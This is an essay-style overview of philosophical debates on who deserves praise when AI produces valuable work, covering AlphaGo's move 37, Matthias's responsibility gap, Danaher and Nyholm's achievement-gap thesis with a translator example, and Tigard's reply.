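# Achievement gaps and positive responsibility gaps when AI produces valuable work

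## Praise, credit and responsibility gaps

When an artificial intelligence system produces something valuable, people may want to praise someone for it but find that nobody quite deserves the praise. Philosophers call this a positive responsibility gap. The term adapts an older one, "responsibility gap", which philosophers had used mostly for harms that seem to call for blame when nobody is a fitting target for it. A related term, "achievement gap", refers to the chances to accomplish something that people lose when machines take over their tasks. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist, and about who should get the praise if they don't.

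The usual example is AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from DeepMind. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, by four games to one in Seoul. The company pledged the $1 million prize to UNICEF, science and technology charities and Go organisations, according to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), the running account of the match by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

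People remember the 37th move of game two. Hassabis recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that commentators at first took it for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. Lee told reporters after the game that he was "speechless", the American Go E-Journal (2016) reported. On Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo, put the odds of a human choosing the move at one in ten thousand, a figure he took from the program's own calculations.

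It is unclear who deserves praise for AlphaGo's move 37. The engineers did not think of it. One of them said at the time that the team had supplied the data and the training algorithms and had no idea what moves would come out. Human experts had some part in it, because AlphaGo learned from records of their games before playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. A DeepMind employee, Aja Huang, placed the stone on the board for the program.

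### Four things that people call credit

Part of the trouble is the word. People use "credit" for several different responses to good work, and the match drew all of them.

One can admire the product. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who commentated in English, found "a great beauty" in the opening of game two. Telech (2022), in *Praise*, a survey of philosophical accounts of praise, compares this sort of remark to praise for mountains and sunsets. Such praise evaluates a thing favourably and implies nothing about who, if anyone, was responsible for it.

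One can also identify someone as the cause of an outcome without praising or blaming them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates causal from moral responsibility with the case of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it may be wrong to blame them for it. Similarly, Huang's hand caused the stone to land where it did, but it would be odd to congratulate him on the move.

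Praising an agent goes further. On Telech's account, it treats the agent as responsible and gives them credit for something they did. After game three, for example, Redmond congratulated "the people who actually made this accomplishment possible". A person who deserves such praise is praiseworthy even if no one praises them. Philosophers disagree about what praising consists in. It might be a private judgement that the person has earned a good mark, but Telech points out that Satan could judge that a woman had done the right thing for the right reasons and still think her a sucker. Other candidates include a warm emotion, a public act, and an invitation to the person to join in valuing what they did.

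AlphaGo's win also brought rewards, including the winner's purse. The Korea Baduk Association, South Korea's Go body, gave AlphaGo an honorary ninth dan, the highest professional rank, in recognition of its "sincere efforts" to master the game. People can reward someone without thinking well of them.

A positive responsibility gap concerns only praise for agents. Nobody doubts that AlphaGo's move 37 was a good move, that it had causes, or that somebody could have collected the prize money.

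### Control and knowledge

A person must usually meet two conditions to be morally responsible for an action in the sense that makes them open to praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a control condition (did the person act freely?) and a knowledge or "epistemic" condition (was the person aware of what they were doing?). Most philosophers treat the two as separate, though the entry's notes list several who think knowledge is part of control.

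The entry illustrates the knowledge condition with an example in which John presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, unless his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he ignored a warning sign. Philosophers have proposed that, to be responsible, John must be aware of the action itself, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives open to him, but they disagree about each requirement.

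The argument over consequences matters most here. Some writers think John meets the knowledge condition only if he believed that this specific kind of event, Mary breaking her arm, could follow. Others think it is enough if he believed that someone might get hurt. AlphaGo's engineers hoped for strong moves in general but did not foresee move 37, so they meet the knowledge condition for that move if a general expectation is enough, but not if the expectation must be specific.

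### Matthias's responsibility gap

AlphaGo also played badly at times. Fortune (2016) reported that it made a major mistake early in the last game, which worried some observers about the match. That mistake hurt nobody, but twelve years earlier Andreas Matthias, of the University of Kassel, had asked about learning machines whose mistakes hurt people.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine. The operating manual sets out what the machine will do in normal use. An operator who follows the manual can predict what the machine will do, and so controls it and is responsible for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an implicit manual. An owner who burns down the house while using a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible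 if the candle explodes.

A machine that keeps learning in use upsets this arrangement, because nobody can specify in advance what it will do. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult the terrain was, and uses those records to steer. If it drives into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the steering decision rested on data the vehicle gathered after landing. In another example, an office elevator that adapts to the building's traffic leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the optimum, but it can't use that proof to predict or prevent an individual delay like this one.

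Matthias describes the loss of control as gradual. The programmer of ordinary code writes every statement and can find every error. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its maker can only test it and watch. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, often while in service, so its maker has to permit errors in advance. Control is weakest over programs that write other programs and agents that operate out of their makers' sight. Matthias concludes that no one has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them, and he calls this the responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, reads the argument as a dilemma in which we either give up learning machines or accept that they will do things for which nobody can answer.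 Matthias thought giving them up was unrealistic.

Matthias's examples are uneven. In one, a program diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images, and its designers have tuned it to miss fewer tumours at the price of more false alarms. The designers know that some healthy patients will get terrible news as a result. They can argue that the trade was a good one, but not that they failed to foresee the harm. Matthias also concedes, in a footnote, that an elevator company might be responsible for selling its machines without proper warning. So the gap he describes, if there is one, concerns the particular outcome, and someone is still responsible for the decision to build and release the machine.

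### From harms to good outcomes

Matthias mentions gratitude and praise in his opening paragraph, among the responses that responsible people attract, but then writes only about harm. His reasoning applies equally to benefits. In his example, an elevator system learns during a week-long conference on the 34th floor to leave idle cars waiting there, and an executive misses a meeting as a result. Suppose the executive had instead arrived early because of what the system learned. The manufacturer could not have predicted or controlled that either. If this excuses the company from blame for the missed meeting, the company should also get no thanks for the early arrival.

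Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, extend the idea of responsibility gaps to valuable outcomes and apply it to AlphaGo. They write that the programmers created the machine and supervised its use but were not "in any meaningful sense, responsible for its specific successful moves". The phrase "positive responsibility gap" is theirs, and they count achievement gaps as one type because they regard achievement as the positive side of responsibility. They assess achievement by the value of the result, the agent's causal contribution, the cost to the agent and the voluntariness of the effort.

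Their paper opens with Lee, who announced his retirement in November 2019, saying he could no longer be at the top even as the number one. Lee's loss is worth separating from the puzzle about move 37, though the paper ties them closely together, because a stronger human player could also have taken the top place from him, and then there would have been no doubt about whom to praise.

### Why praise is not blame with the sign changed

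Extending Matthias's argument from blame to praise assumes that the two have the same conditions. Eshleman (2014), in *Worthy of Praise*, argues that they do not. He holds that most work on responsibility deals with accountability, the kind associated with resentment, indignation and guilt. Gratitude and esteem instead presuppose what the philosopher Gary Watson called attributability, which means that the action belongs to the agent in a way that reflects well or badly on them as a person. On this view, identifying a praiseworthy agent depends more on whose excellence the result expresses than on who could have been held to account had it gone wrong.

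Telech collects more specific differences, the most important of which concerns motive. A person seems to be blameworthy for a harm if she knew of it and went ahead, even if she was indifferent to it. To be praiseworthy, she apparently has to be moved by what is good about the act. Suppose a hospital manager buys a cancer-detecting program purely because it is cheap, knowing that it will also catch tumours that doctors miss. If she had knowingly bought a program that missed tumours, her control and knowledge would have been enough to blame her, but they do not seem enough to earn her moral praise for the lives saved.

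In this respect praise demands more than blame, so gaps should arise more easily, but in other respects it demands less. Susan Wolf and Dana Nelkin have argued that blame requires the ability to have done otherwise and praise does not. For example, a person too kind to walk past a drowning child still deserves praise for stopping. Praise and blame also differ in fairness. Blaming innocent people wrongs them, whereas praising someone who did nothing special does not seem unfair to that person, though others may have cause to complain. We therefore cannot infer the size of the positive gap from the size of the negative one.

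### Motive, effort and result

In Telech's running example, Alicia has experience of immigration law and, though busy with her own work, gives up several hours in a week to help an acquaintance, Bader, with his asylum application. Philosophers disagree about whether praise responds mainly to her generous motive, the sacrifice she makes, or the good she does Bader.

Telech reports the common view that praiseworthy people do the right thing for the right reasons. In a variation on the story, Alicia falsifies documents to give Bader an unfair advantage over other applicants. Bader may well feel grateful, but the cheating hardly makes Alicia praiseworthy. Coleen Macnamara, whom Telech also discusses, holds that praise always responds to the good in an action, whether the action was a duty or went beyond one.

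Effort seems to count toward praise as one sign of commitment among several. Danaher and Nyholm borrow a definition of effort from Hannah Maslen, Julian Savulescu and Carin Hunt: a capacity to overcome aversive experiences. By that measure, a first-time marathon runner exerts far more effort on the day than a professional does, but the amateur's race is not the greater achievement. The professional has sacrificed in other ways, through years of training and time away from family. A person also cannot earn more praise by making a job arbitrarily harder, and Mozart's operas are no less an achievement if he wrote them with ease.

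The results of an act depend partly on luck. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman denies that an act's consequences, even foreseen ones, add to the blame a person earns by deciding on it. If the same held for praise, AlphaGo's makers would have earned all their praise before the first game began, and there would be no gap over move 37 because no further praise would be due. That is a lot to accept in order to close the gap. It would also mean that Lee deserved no extra praise for the success of his 78th move in game four, which Redmond called "really brilliant" and which helped Lee to his only win.

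The moral examples fit Go imperfectly, since playing a good move is not a kindness, and Telech surveys only moral praise. Danaher and Nyholm consider Lee's victories more or less neutral in value but still think him praiseworthy, because the victories displayed personal excellences. In games, and probably in much of science and art, praise depends on skill in the way that moral praise depends on motive. Move 78 showed Lee's understanding of Go. Move 37 showed the engineers' skill at building learning systems, but it also showed an understanding of Go that, by their own account, they did not have.

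### Deserved praise and useful praise

All of this assumes that praise is a response to what someone has done. An older tradition justifies praise by its effects on future behavior. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is to ask where a motive should be applied for reward and punishment to be effective, and J. J. C. Smart held in 1961 that to praise a class of actions is to encourage people to do more of them. On this approach, move 37 poses little difficulty. If applauding DeepMind's staff would lead to more useful programs, they are the right people to applaud, whether or not any of them foresaw the move.

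The approach closes the gap by making praise very easy to justify. Smart accepted that we might have to praise actions we do not really approve of, or hide our approval of other actions, if the effects were better. The same reasoning would recommend praising an idle manager whenever doing so improved the department's mood. R. Jay Wallace's objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia presents as a point about blame, also applies to praise. Attitudes such as blame focus on the person who did the thing, while a policy of producing good effects covers anyone the response might influence.

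A claim that there is a positive responsibility gap must therefore be a claim about merit, and Telech distinguishes two versions of merit. On the first, desert, justice requires that people who deserve praise receive it. On the second, fittingness, praise is correct when it accurately appraises the person's action, much as fear is correct when its object is dangerous. Fittingness is the weaker relation and the more useful one for cases like AlphaGo, since one can ask whether praise for move 37 would be accurate without first settling whether anybody has a right to it. Whether praise is accurate also does not depend on whether the praiser has good evidence. A commentator who does not know which engineer did what may lack grounds for praising any of them in particular, but there is no responsibility gap if one of them is praiseworthy.

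## How automation weakens claims to credit

Machines often take over work that people used to do and get credit for. Danaher and Nyholm argue that this weakens workers' claims to credit, even if they keep their jobs and the product is as good as before. They assess achievement by four variables, and automation tends to reduce all of them except voluntariness, so workers are left with fewer or lesser achievements. They count this as a loss because achievement is part of what makes work meaningful.

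The variables come from Gwen Bradford's theory of achievement and from an account of praiseworthiness by Hannah Maslen, Julian Savulescu and Carin Hunt. The two accounts differ about effort, and this difference matters a good deal when a machine's purpose is to save effort.

### Bradford on achievement

Bradford (2016) defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product, in *Featured Philosop-her*, a short summary of her book on the subject. The product need not be valuable. Running a marathon in record time is a great achievement even though crossing a finish line does nobody much good. The process must be difficult for the person doing it, so tying shoelaces is not an achievement for most people but may be one for a man with one arm. Reaching the summit of Everest is an achievement for someone who climbs it but not for someone who takes a helicopter.

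The competence requirement excludes people who work hard with no idea what they are doing. *Review of Gwen Bradford* (von Kriegstein, 2016) explains that, on Bradford's view, a person causes something competently if she has enough justified true beliefs about how her actions bring it about. How many she needs depends on the activity, and building a robot takes more than tying a shoe. Bradford allows some luck, and counts the development of penicillin as an achievement although luck played a large part in it.

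Bradford measures a task's difficulty by how intense an effort it requires of the particular person doing it. On this view, if Michael Phelps had to try no harder to win Olympic gold than a third-grader does to swim a mile within an hour, the gold medal was no more of an achievement for him than the mile is for the child. Von Kriegstein finds this hard to accept.

Effort also explains much of an achievement's value. In *The Value of Achievements*, Bradford (2012) argues that only part of this value comes from the product. Difficult activity exercises the will, which she regards as a characteristic human capacity, and she holds that exercising it is good in itself. If she is right, a machine that makes a job easy can make doing it less valuable without changing the product.

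### Costly commitment

Maslen, Savulescu and Hunt (2019), in *Praiseworthiness and Motivational Enhancement*, wrote about drugs rather than machines. In their example, Jacek and Maurice both find marathon training a huge effort and both finish in 2 hours 58 minutes, but Maurice has taken a drug that makes training less of a burden. If everything else about the two men is equal, Maurice deserves less praise. But other things may not be equal, because Maurice might use the drug to train for longer, or might accept a greater risk of injury, and his decision to take it might show how seriously he takes his goal.

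Their general view is that praise responds to "costly commitment". A committed person voluntarily keeps giving priority to some valuable end and spends limited resources on it, such as time, money, energy and the chance to do other things. Effort is only one of these costs. Maslen and colleagues suggest that the cost and strength of the commitment combine with the value of the end by multiplication, so that roughly:

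praise = (cost + strength of commitment) × value of the end

Nobody could put real numbers into this account, but it explains why a person who devotes herself to counting blades of grass deserves little or no praise. The value of the counting is close to zero, so a larger cost makes almost no difference. Cost here means the cost the person expected to bear. Value is also relative to what the person was capable of, so people with modest talents can earn as much praise as anyone.

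On this account a person can deserve praise without much effort. Mozart may be one example, and Maslen and colleagues mention Usain Bolt smiling at the cameras as he wins an Olympic final. Bolt had trained for years, so one could reply that his effort came earlier. That reply does not apply to a case in Karlan's *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, in which a virtuoso violinist comes into existence in a swamp and, three seconds later, flawlessly performs a Paganini concerto. Karlan thinks the performance would be a real achievement. Perhaps it would, but one might admire the playing and still hesitate to praise a player who had done nothing to acquire the ability.

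Effort is not sufficient either, as the first-time marathon runner shows, and making a task harder on purpose can even reduce the praise someone deserves. Maslen and colleagues imagine a researcher, John, who could do the calculations for a treatment for a deadly virus by hand or with a new tool. If he did them by hand, he might fail, putting hundreds of lives at risk. Even if he succeeded, he would deserve less praise than if he had used the tool.

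In *The Ethics of Motivational Neuro-Doping in Sport*, Bowman-Smart and Savulescu (2020) apply the same model to athletes and conclude that the athlete who most deserves praise may not be the one who most deserves the prize.

### Danaher and Nyholm's four variables

Danaher and Nyholm combine the two accounts into a list of things to weigh together:

- The value of the output. A neutral result can count as an achievement, but a more valuable one makes for a greater achievement, other things being equal.
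- The person's causal contribution. It must be significant and not mainly a matter of luck. A lottery winner did buy the ticket but hardly achieved the win.
- The cost of the person's commitment, which includes training and sacrifice as well as effort on the day.
- Voluntariness. A billionaire who gives away a fortune at gunpoint deserves less credit than one who chooses to.

They are stricter than Bradford about value, because they exclude bad outcomes, whereas she accepts that an art heist can be an achievement. But they are looser about competence. Suppose an editor who reads no Polish puts Polish novels through a translation program and gets a good English version every time. She caused the result, and it wasn't luck, but translating the novels is not her achievement. Bradford's competence requirement explains why more directly than a rule excluding luck does, because the editor knows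 almost nothing about how the Polish became English.

### Replacement and collaboration

In total replacement, machines take over every task in a job. In what Danaher and Nyholm call collaborative displacement, people keep some of the tasks and work alongside the machines. They use a car factory to illustrate three forms. In supervisory collaboration, engineers design the car and robots build it. In maintenance collaboration, people repair and reprogram the robots. In order-following collaboration, an algorithm works out the best design and people build the car to match. Real jobs may combine all three.

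When automation fully replaces a worker, that worker clearly has no output to claim credit for. According to *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024), the philosopher Daniel Tigard agrees that workers can miss out on achievements but denies that this is a kind of responsibility gap.

Collaboration is harder to assess. Danaher and Nyholm judge value by the worker's own task as well as the final product, because someone can do trivial work, such as stapling papers together, for an organisation whose output is valuable. They compare maintenance workers to a touring musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but don't perform it. They later suggest that it might help to think of the result as a team's. Workers who follow an algorithm's orders lose the chance to be independent and creative. Danaher and Nyholm's example is an Amazon warehouse worker who collects goods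 along a route that an algorithm has planned. Scripter doubts that choosing a route through a warehouse was ever much of an achievement.

Supervisors keep the strongest claim to credit because they still do the creative part of the work. But Danaher and Nyholm argue that only a small elite gets such jobs, and that when a system learns for itself, its supervisors may not be responsible for its particular successes. They give AlphaGo's programmers as an example of the second problem.

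The cost of commitment falls for supervisors, order-followers and maintenance workers, because employers usually buy machines to save labor. Supervisors no longer have to do the physical work or, with a system like AlphaGo, find a strategy. Order-followers no longer have to plan. An Uber driver, for example, does not have to look for passengers or work out the route. Maintenance workers no longer have to make the product, though keeping the machines running may take new effort.

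Automation also weakens the causal link between workers and products. When a robot takes over the welding, the former welder no longer makes the welds, and if she now repairs the robot, she contributes to them only indirectly. A worker who follows orders still has a direct physical part in making the product but no part in planning it, while a supervisor helps plan the product without physically making it.

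Danaher and Nyholm's argument depends little on voluntariness. Machines do not force anyone to work, and many people already have to work for the money. Automation may narrow their choice of jobs further, but even that would do little to weaken their claims to achievement, because Danaher and Nyholm think a person can achieve something under compulsion. Running a marathon at gunpoint, for example, is still remarkable.

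Danaher and Nyholm depart here from their source, Maslen and colleagues, who treat voluntariness as a minimum condition of praise, although a low one. Maslen and colleagues would not praise offenders for useful community service done against their will. One could reconcile the two views by saying that the marathon runner achieves something but deserves no praise for it. Danaher and Nyholm cannot easily say this, however, because they use praiseworthiness to help decide what counts as an achievement.

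### A translator before and after

Suppose a translator, Ewa, has put a Polish novel into English. Her translation is valuable because it gives English readers a good book that they could not otherwise read. Her contribution is about as large as a translator's can be, since she chose every sentence and can explain why the hero's grandmother speaks in a particular dialect. The work took eight months, on top of the years she spent learning Polish. She also did it voluntarily, turning down better-paid legal work.

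Her publisher then brings in an AI system, and Ewa supervises it. She tells it what tone to aim for, invents the grandmother's dialect, checks each draft against the Polish and sends weak chapters back. The book takes six weeks and is just as good. It requires less effort from her, though she still needs her Polish to catch mistakes. Her contribution now varies across the book. The grandmother's voice is still hers, but in chapter nine the system produces an English pun on the name of a town, where Ewa would have settled for a footnote, and she only recognizes that it is good.

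If the publisher instead gives her a maintenance job, she updates lists of terms and repairs files where the software has garbled the accents. The novel may depend on her work, but she writes none of its English. Her days may be no easier than before, but most of her effort no longer goes into translating.

In an order-following job, software sends a worker single sentences from many books, each with two possible translations, and she clicks on the better one. She has a real effect on each sentence but no control over any book. The work may take so much effort that it exhausts her, even though each decision has very little value.

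Voluntariness matters more in this example than Danaher and Nyholm's treatment suggests. Maslen and colleagues imagine a coach who puts a motivational drug in his team's breakfast. The athletes still train voluntarily, but taking the drug doesn't show their commitment, because they did not choose it. Similarly, if Ewa had picked the AI system herself to bring more Polish novels into English, using it would be part of her commitment to that goal, but if the publisher imposed it, using it shows only that she wanted to keep her job.

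### Is supervision a lesser contribution?

The line between human supervision and machine work is less clear with generative AI than in the car factory, where people do the thinking and machines do the heavy work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper about human effort in AI-assisted work, ends with a statement of who did what. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 contributed to the mathematical model, the simulation code, the literature search, the drafting and the figures. The human author, J.L., supplied the original observation and the main hypothesis, directed the research, evaluated every claim and approved the text. According to the statement, J.L.'s mental effort still grew in proportion to the paper's complexity.

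This is one person's description of one project, but it shows why a single verdict on supervision is inadequate. It is clear whom to praise for the hypothesis. Credit for turning it into mathematics is harder to assign, because J.L. directed and checked that step but did not do it alone.

Assigning percentages of credit would not help much when contributions depend on each other. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) describes how this can happen in AI-assisted information theory research. A person reduces a problem to a simpler one, which allows an AI system to produce a lemma (a minor result used to prove a larger one), and the lemma allows the person to finish the proof. If nobody could have finished without both parts, there is no obvious sense in which the person did 60% of it. The paper recommends explaining the roles instead, and does not address how to allocate credit. Danaher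 and Nyholm describe automation as severing the link between workers and products, but this description fits a welding robot better than this proof.

A supervisor may also need considerable skill. Rousse and Scapini describe directing AI systems as a new form of expertise, which requires the judgment to guide, assess and take responsibility for the work. They warn that the same systems may remove the junior jobs in which people acquire that judgment. Ewa can supervise well because she translated for years without help. A successor without that experience might send back the same chapters for worse reasons, or accept a fluent sentence that mistranslates the Polish. On Bradford's account, the successor would be less competent and would have a weaker claim to the book, even if the book turned out equally well.

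Bradford sets the threshold for difficulty according to the kind of activity. Von Kriegstein objects that whether something is an achievement then depends on how the person assessing it chooses to classify it. Ewa's six weeks look easy as a way of translating a novel, but they may be unusually demanding as a way of supervising software. Neither description is wrong, so Bradford's theory does not determine how much she has achieved until someone picks one.

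Evidence about ordinary judgments is also inconclusive. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants considered cases in which a person and an AI system hacked bank accounts, one giving the instruction and the other carrying it out. They judged the person to be more of a cause than the AI in both roles. If people thought the same way about good outcomes, they would give a person who follows an AI's instructions more credit than Danaher and Nyholm do. But these outcomes were crimes, and people may be more likely to see a human as the cause when they are looking for someone to blame.

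People who use AI are often harder on themselves. One programming student told the interviewers for *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), "I definitely feel less accomplished after I use AI". Several others said the same, though some felt only a little less accomplished. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, notes that people who revise AI drafts report feeling less ownership. These feelings fit Danaher and Nyholm's argument, but feelings can be mistaken. If Maurice trained twice as long for his marathon as Jacek did for his, he could be wrong to feel less proud.

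### Where the costs go

Danaher and Nyholm expect the objection that automation shifts workers' burdens instead of removing them. An Uber driver may save the effort of finding passengers but work longer hours and try harder to please them for the sake of ratings. They reply that some of the new burdens are arbitrary or counterproductive, since the driver may be working longer only because platforms have pushed down pay. They add that a worker who bears greater burdens for a less valuable output, as the warehouse worker does, has still lost something.

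Both replies work for Ewa's order-following job but less well for her supervisory one. Hendrick, in *AI Brain Fry, Workslop and the Ironies of Automation*, revives Bainbridge's point from some forty years ago that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to be the hardest and most ambiguous part of the work. If the software handles the plain narrative, Ewa will spend her days on dialect, jokes and sentences that are unclear even in Polish. This effort is not arbitrary, because the book would be worse without it, and it goes into the novel itself rather than some lesser output.

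Workers can also use the time and effort they save to produce more. In another of Maslen and colleagues' examples, John can put the same total effort and time into developing one vaccine or three vaccines for different diseases. He would put less into each of the three than into the single one, but he deserves more praise for the three. Ewa could likewise translate about five novels in the time that one used to take her. Scripter similarly argues that automating one medical task, such as diagnosis, may help doctors achieve more at the larger task of healing people. Whether Ewa gains depends partly on who controls the time she saves. If her publisher uses it to dismiss four other translators, she may still gain, but translators as a group do not.

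### Easier methods

Danaher and Nyholm accept that finding an easier way to do something can itself be an achievement. The credit goes to whoever finds it. John did not invent his calculation tool, so his claim to extra praise rests on having chosen it when the choice mattered. Once every laboratory uses the tool, choosing it no longer justifies extra praise.

Karlan separates the worry that AI will make achievements too easy from the worry that it will displace the people who might have achieved them. He thinks the first worry is mostly mistaken, because people respond to better methods by attempting harder things. Chess programs have been stronger than the best players for decades, yet the game is more popular than ever, judging by the number of people registered on its largest website, and players have learned new openings from the programs. A winning gymnastic vault from the 1940s might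 look childish today, but nobody concludes that gymnasts achieve less now.

He takes displacement more seriously. Before DeepMind's AlphaFold program, predicting a protein's folded shape from its sequence took rare skill, and universities paid people who had it because biologists needed the structures. If software supplies the structures, a person could still learn to predict them as a kind of game, but universities would probably stop paying for it. Chess tournaments are different because people want to watch other people play. Some readers may care in the same way about who translated a novel, but a publisher that wants only a readable English text has no such reason to keep Ewa.

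Hirji's *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) gives a more basic reason to doubt that ease is the main problem. It argues that theories based on difficulty focus too narrowly on the will, and that an achievement may express other human capacities instead. Karlan discusses Hirji's example of a brother and sister in Elizabethan England who both have a gift for poetry. The brother gets every opportunity and writes great poems, while the sister has to fit her writing around housework and writes worse ones. A theory based on difficulty seems to imply that her struggle adds value, even though it kept her from developing her gift.

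If Hirji is right, Danaher and Nyholm's argument about effort is weaker than their argument about causal contribution. A virtuoso's performance expresses skill even when it is easy. Likewise, Ewa's version of the grandmother's dialect would be an achievement even if it had come to her in an afternoon. The software produced the pun in chapter nine, so the pun would be no more hers if it had taken the software a month.

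## Whether a missing recipient of praise is a gap

Ewa deserves no credit for the pun in chapter nine, because the software generated it. If nobody else deserves credit either, Danaher and Nyholm would call this a positive responsibility gap. In a reply to them, Daniel Tigard shares their worry about what automation does to workers but denies that it creates a gap in responsibility. In his view, when nobody deserves praise for a result, no praise is missing.

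### Worthy of X for Y in virtue of Z

Tigard begins with a formula from the philosopher David Shoemaker, who describes responsible agents as "worthy of X for Y in virtue of Z". X is a response such as praise or blame, Y is the action or attitude it responds to, and Z is the capacity that makes the response appropriate. If Tigard blames a friend for forgetting his birthday, X is the blame, Y is the forgetting, and Z is her ability to have known the date.

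Danaher and Nyholm describe achievements as a positive form of responsibility. Tigard objects that an achievement is something people get praised for, like honesty, kindness or saving lives, and is not itself a response to anybody. On this view, a shortage of achievements is no more a gap in responsibility than a shortage of kindness would be.

Tigard is right that an achievement is something a person is responsible for, but so is a harm, and nobody takes that to show that Matthias's responsibility gap is a confusion. Matthias claims that a harm has occurred and that nobody has the control or knowledge that would make blame appropriate. Danaher and Nyholm can likewise claim that a good result has occurred and that nobody has the control or knowledge that would make praise appropriate. Tigard sees this and restates their view in this form before attacking it.

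The formula is more useful for showing how much of the "achievement gap" Tigard accepts. He agrees that workers may accomplish less than they used to, but he does not agree that this leaves praise without a recipient.

### Four kinds of automation

Tigard adapts his test from a definition of responsibility gaps by Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer. On his version, there is an achievement gap only if both of these are true at the same time:

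1. It seems fitting to praise someone for a workplace achievement.
2. There is no one whom it is fitting to praise for it.

He then goes through Danaher and Nyholm's forms of automation and argues that none of them meets both conditions.

When AI replaces human workers entirely, there is nobody to praise. But Tigard thinks there is nothing to praise anyone for either, because Danaher and Nyholm define achievement in human terms, such as acting voluntarily and making sacrifices for a commitment. A fully automated factory may make excellent cars, but by that definition the cars are not achievements.

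Maintenance workers have little to do while the machines run, so most of the time the factory is much like a fully automated one. If a mechanic repairs a broken machine, people may want to praise someone for restarting production, and they can praise the mechanic.

Tigard suggests that when people follow orders to build a car that an algorithm designed, one might praise them for their attention to detail, or for their humility in working under a machine, but probably not for the excellent design. If someone does want to praise them for the car, that praise has a recipient.

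A gap seems most plausible in the case of supervisors, since they are still in charge. Tigard imagines the head of a distribution center for household goods. If she deserves praise for the center's output, there is a recipient. If she contributes too little to deserve it, Tigard thinks many people will not feel that praise is called for.

Tigard asks whether the workers who assemble a car deserve praise for its design, finds that they are poor candidates, and infers that praise does not seem fitting at all. This inference moves too quickly from particular people to people in general. Someone who reads a clever unsigned poem may think that whoever wrote it deserves praise, without having anyone in mind. Likewise, one can feel that somebody deserves praise for the car's design without feeling that the assembly workers do.

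He also treats an inclination to praise the assembly workers as enough to make them recipients of praise. But his definition requires someone whom it *is* fitting to praise, and people can be inclined to praise someone who doesn't merit it. If that is happening here, praise seems fitting but nobody merits it, so the case meets his test for a gap.

### The automated birthday greeting

If the reader of the unsigned poem learned that a computer program wrote it, Tigard would expect her to stop thinking that anyone deserves praise. In his example, a long-lost friend sends him a birthday greeting, and he feels grateful that the friend remembered. When he learns that the friend's digital calendar sent it automatically, he concludes that gratitude was never fitting, not that it is fitting but lacks a recipient.

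Tigard answers an objection about supervisors. A visitor might admire the head of an automated warehouse, then learn how little she does. Praise seems fitting at first, and later there is nobody to praise, so both conditions for a gap appear to be met. Tigard replies that they are never met at the same time, because when the visitor learns there is nobody to praise, praise also stops seeming fitting.

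The greeting is a convenient example for Tigard because a birthday greeting matters mostly as a sign that somebody remembered, and it loses nearly all its value once the recipient learns about the calendar. The poem, however, is still good. Tigard could say that the reader now admires it only as a product, the way people admire a sunset. He may be right, but she was admiring its wit, which a sunset doesn't have and which she would ordinarily credit to a writer.

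### Two meanings of "fitting"

Much depends on what it means for praise to "seem fitting". It could mean that someone deserves the praise. In that case, Tigard's two conditions contradict each other, or come so close that only a person who had made a mistake could think both were true. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, turn this into an argument against gaps in blame. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, although nobody can blame any human being for it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

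1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
2. Nobody can have a reason to do what cannot be done.
3. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute it to someone.
4. But a responsibility gap is a case in which blame is fitting and it is impossible to attribute it to anyone, so there cannot be one.

The same reasoning applies to praise. If this is what Tigard means, his argument succeeds, but it does not need the car factory example, because no form of automation, real or imagined, could produce a gap of this kind. It is hard to believe that Danaher and Nyholm were worried about such a gap.

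Alternatively, "praise seems fitting" could mean that a person would have earned praise for producing the same kind of result. Johannes Himmelreich used this kind of comparison in 2019 to define a responsibility gap as a case where a machine that is not a moral agent does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020) contains a similar comparison, about a weapon that does what would be a war crime if a human had done it.

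With this meaning, the two conditions are compatible, and AlphaGo's move 37 may well satisfy both. A human who found move 37 would have deserved praise, as Lee did for move 78. If nobody at DeepMind deserves praise for that particular move, there is a gap.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine without moral agency is better compared to a young child than to a competent adult, and people don't think blame is missing when a young child does damage. The same reasoning applies to praise in Go. If a toddler dropped a stone on the winning point, nobody would look for the person who deserved the credit.

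The comparison also produces far too many gaps. A woman who could find the square root of any twelve-digit number in half a second would amaze people. A pocket calculator can do the same, and nobody feels that any praise is missing. Under this definition, every calculator would create a positive responsibility gap, so the definition is not much use.

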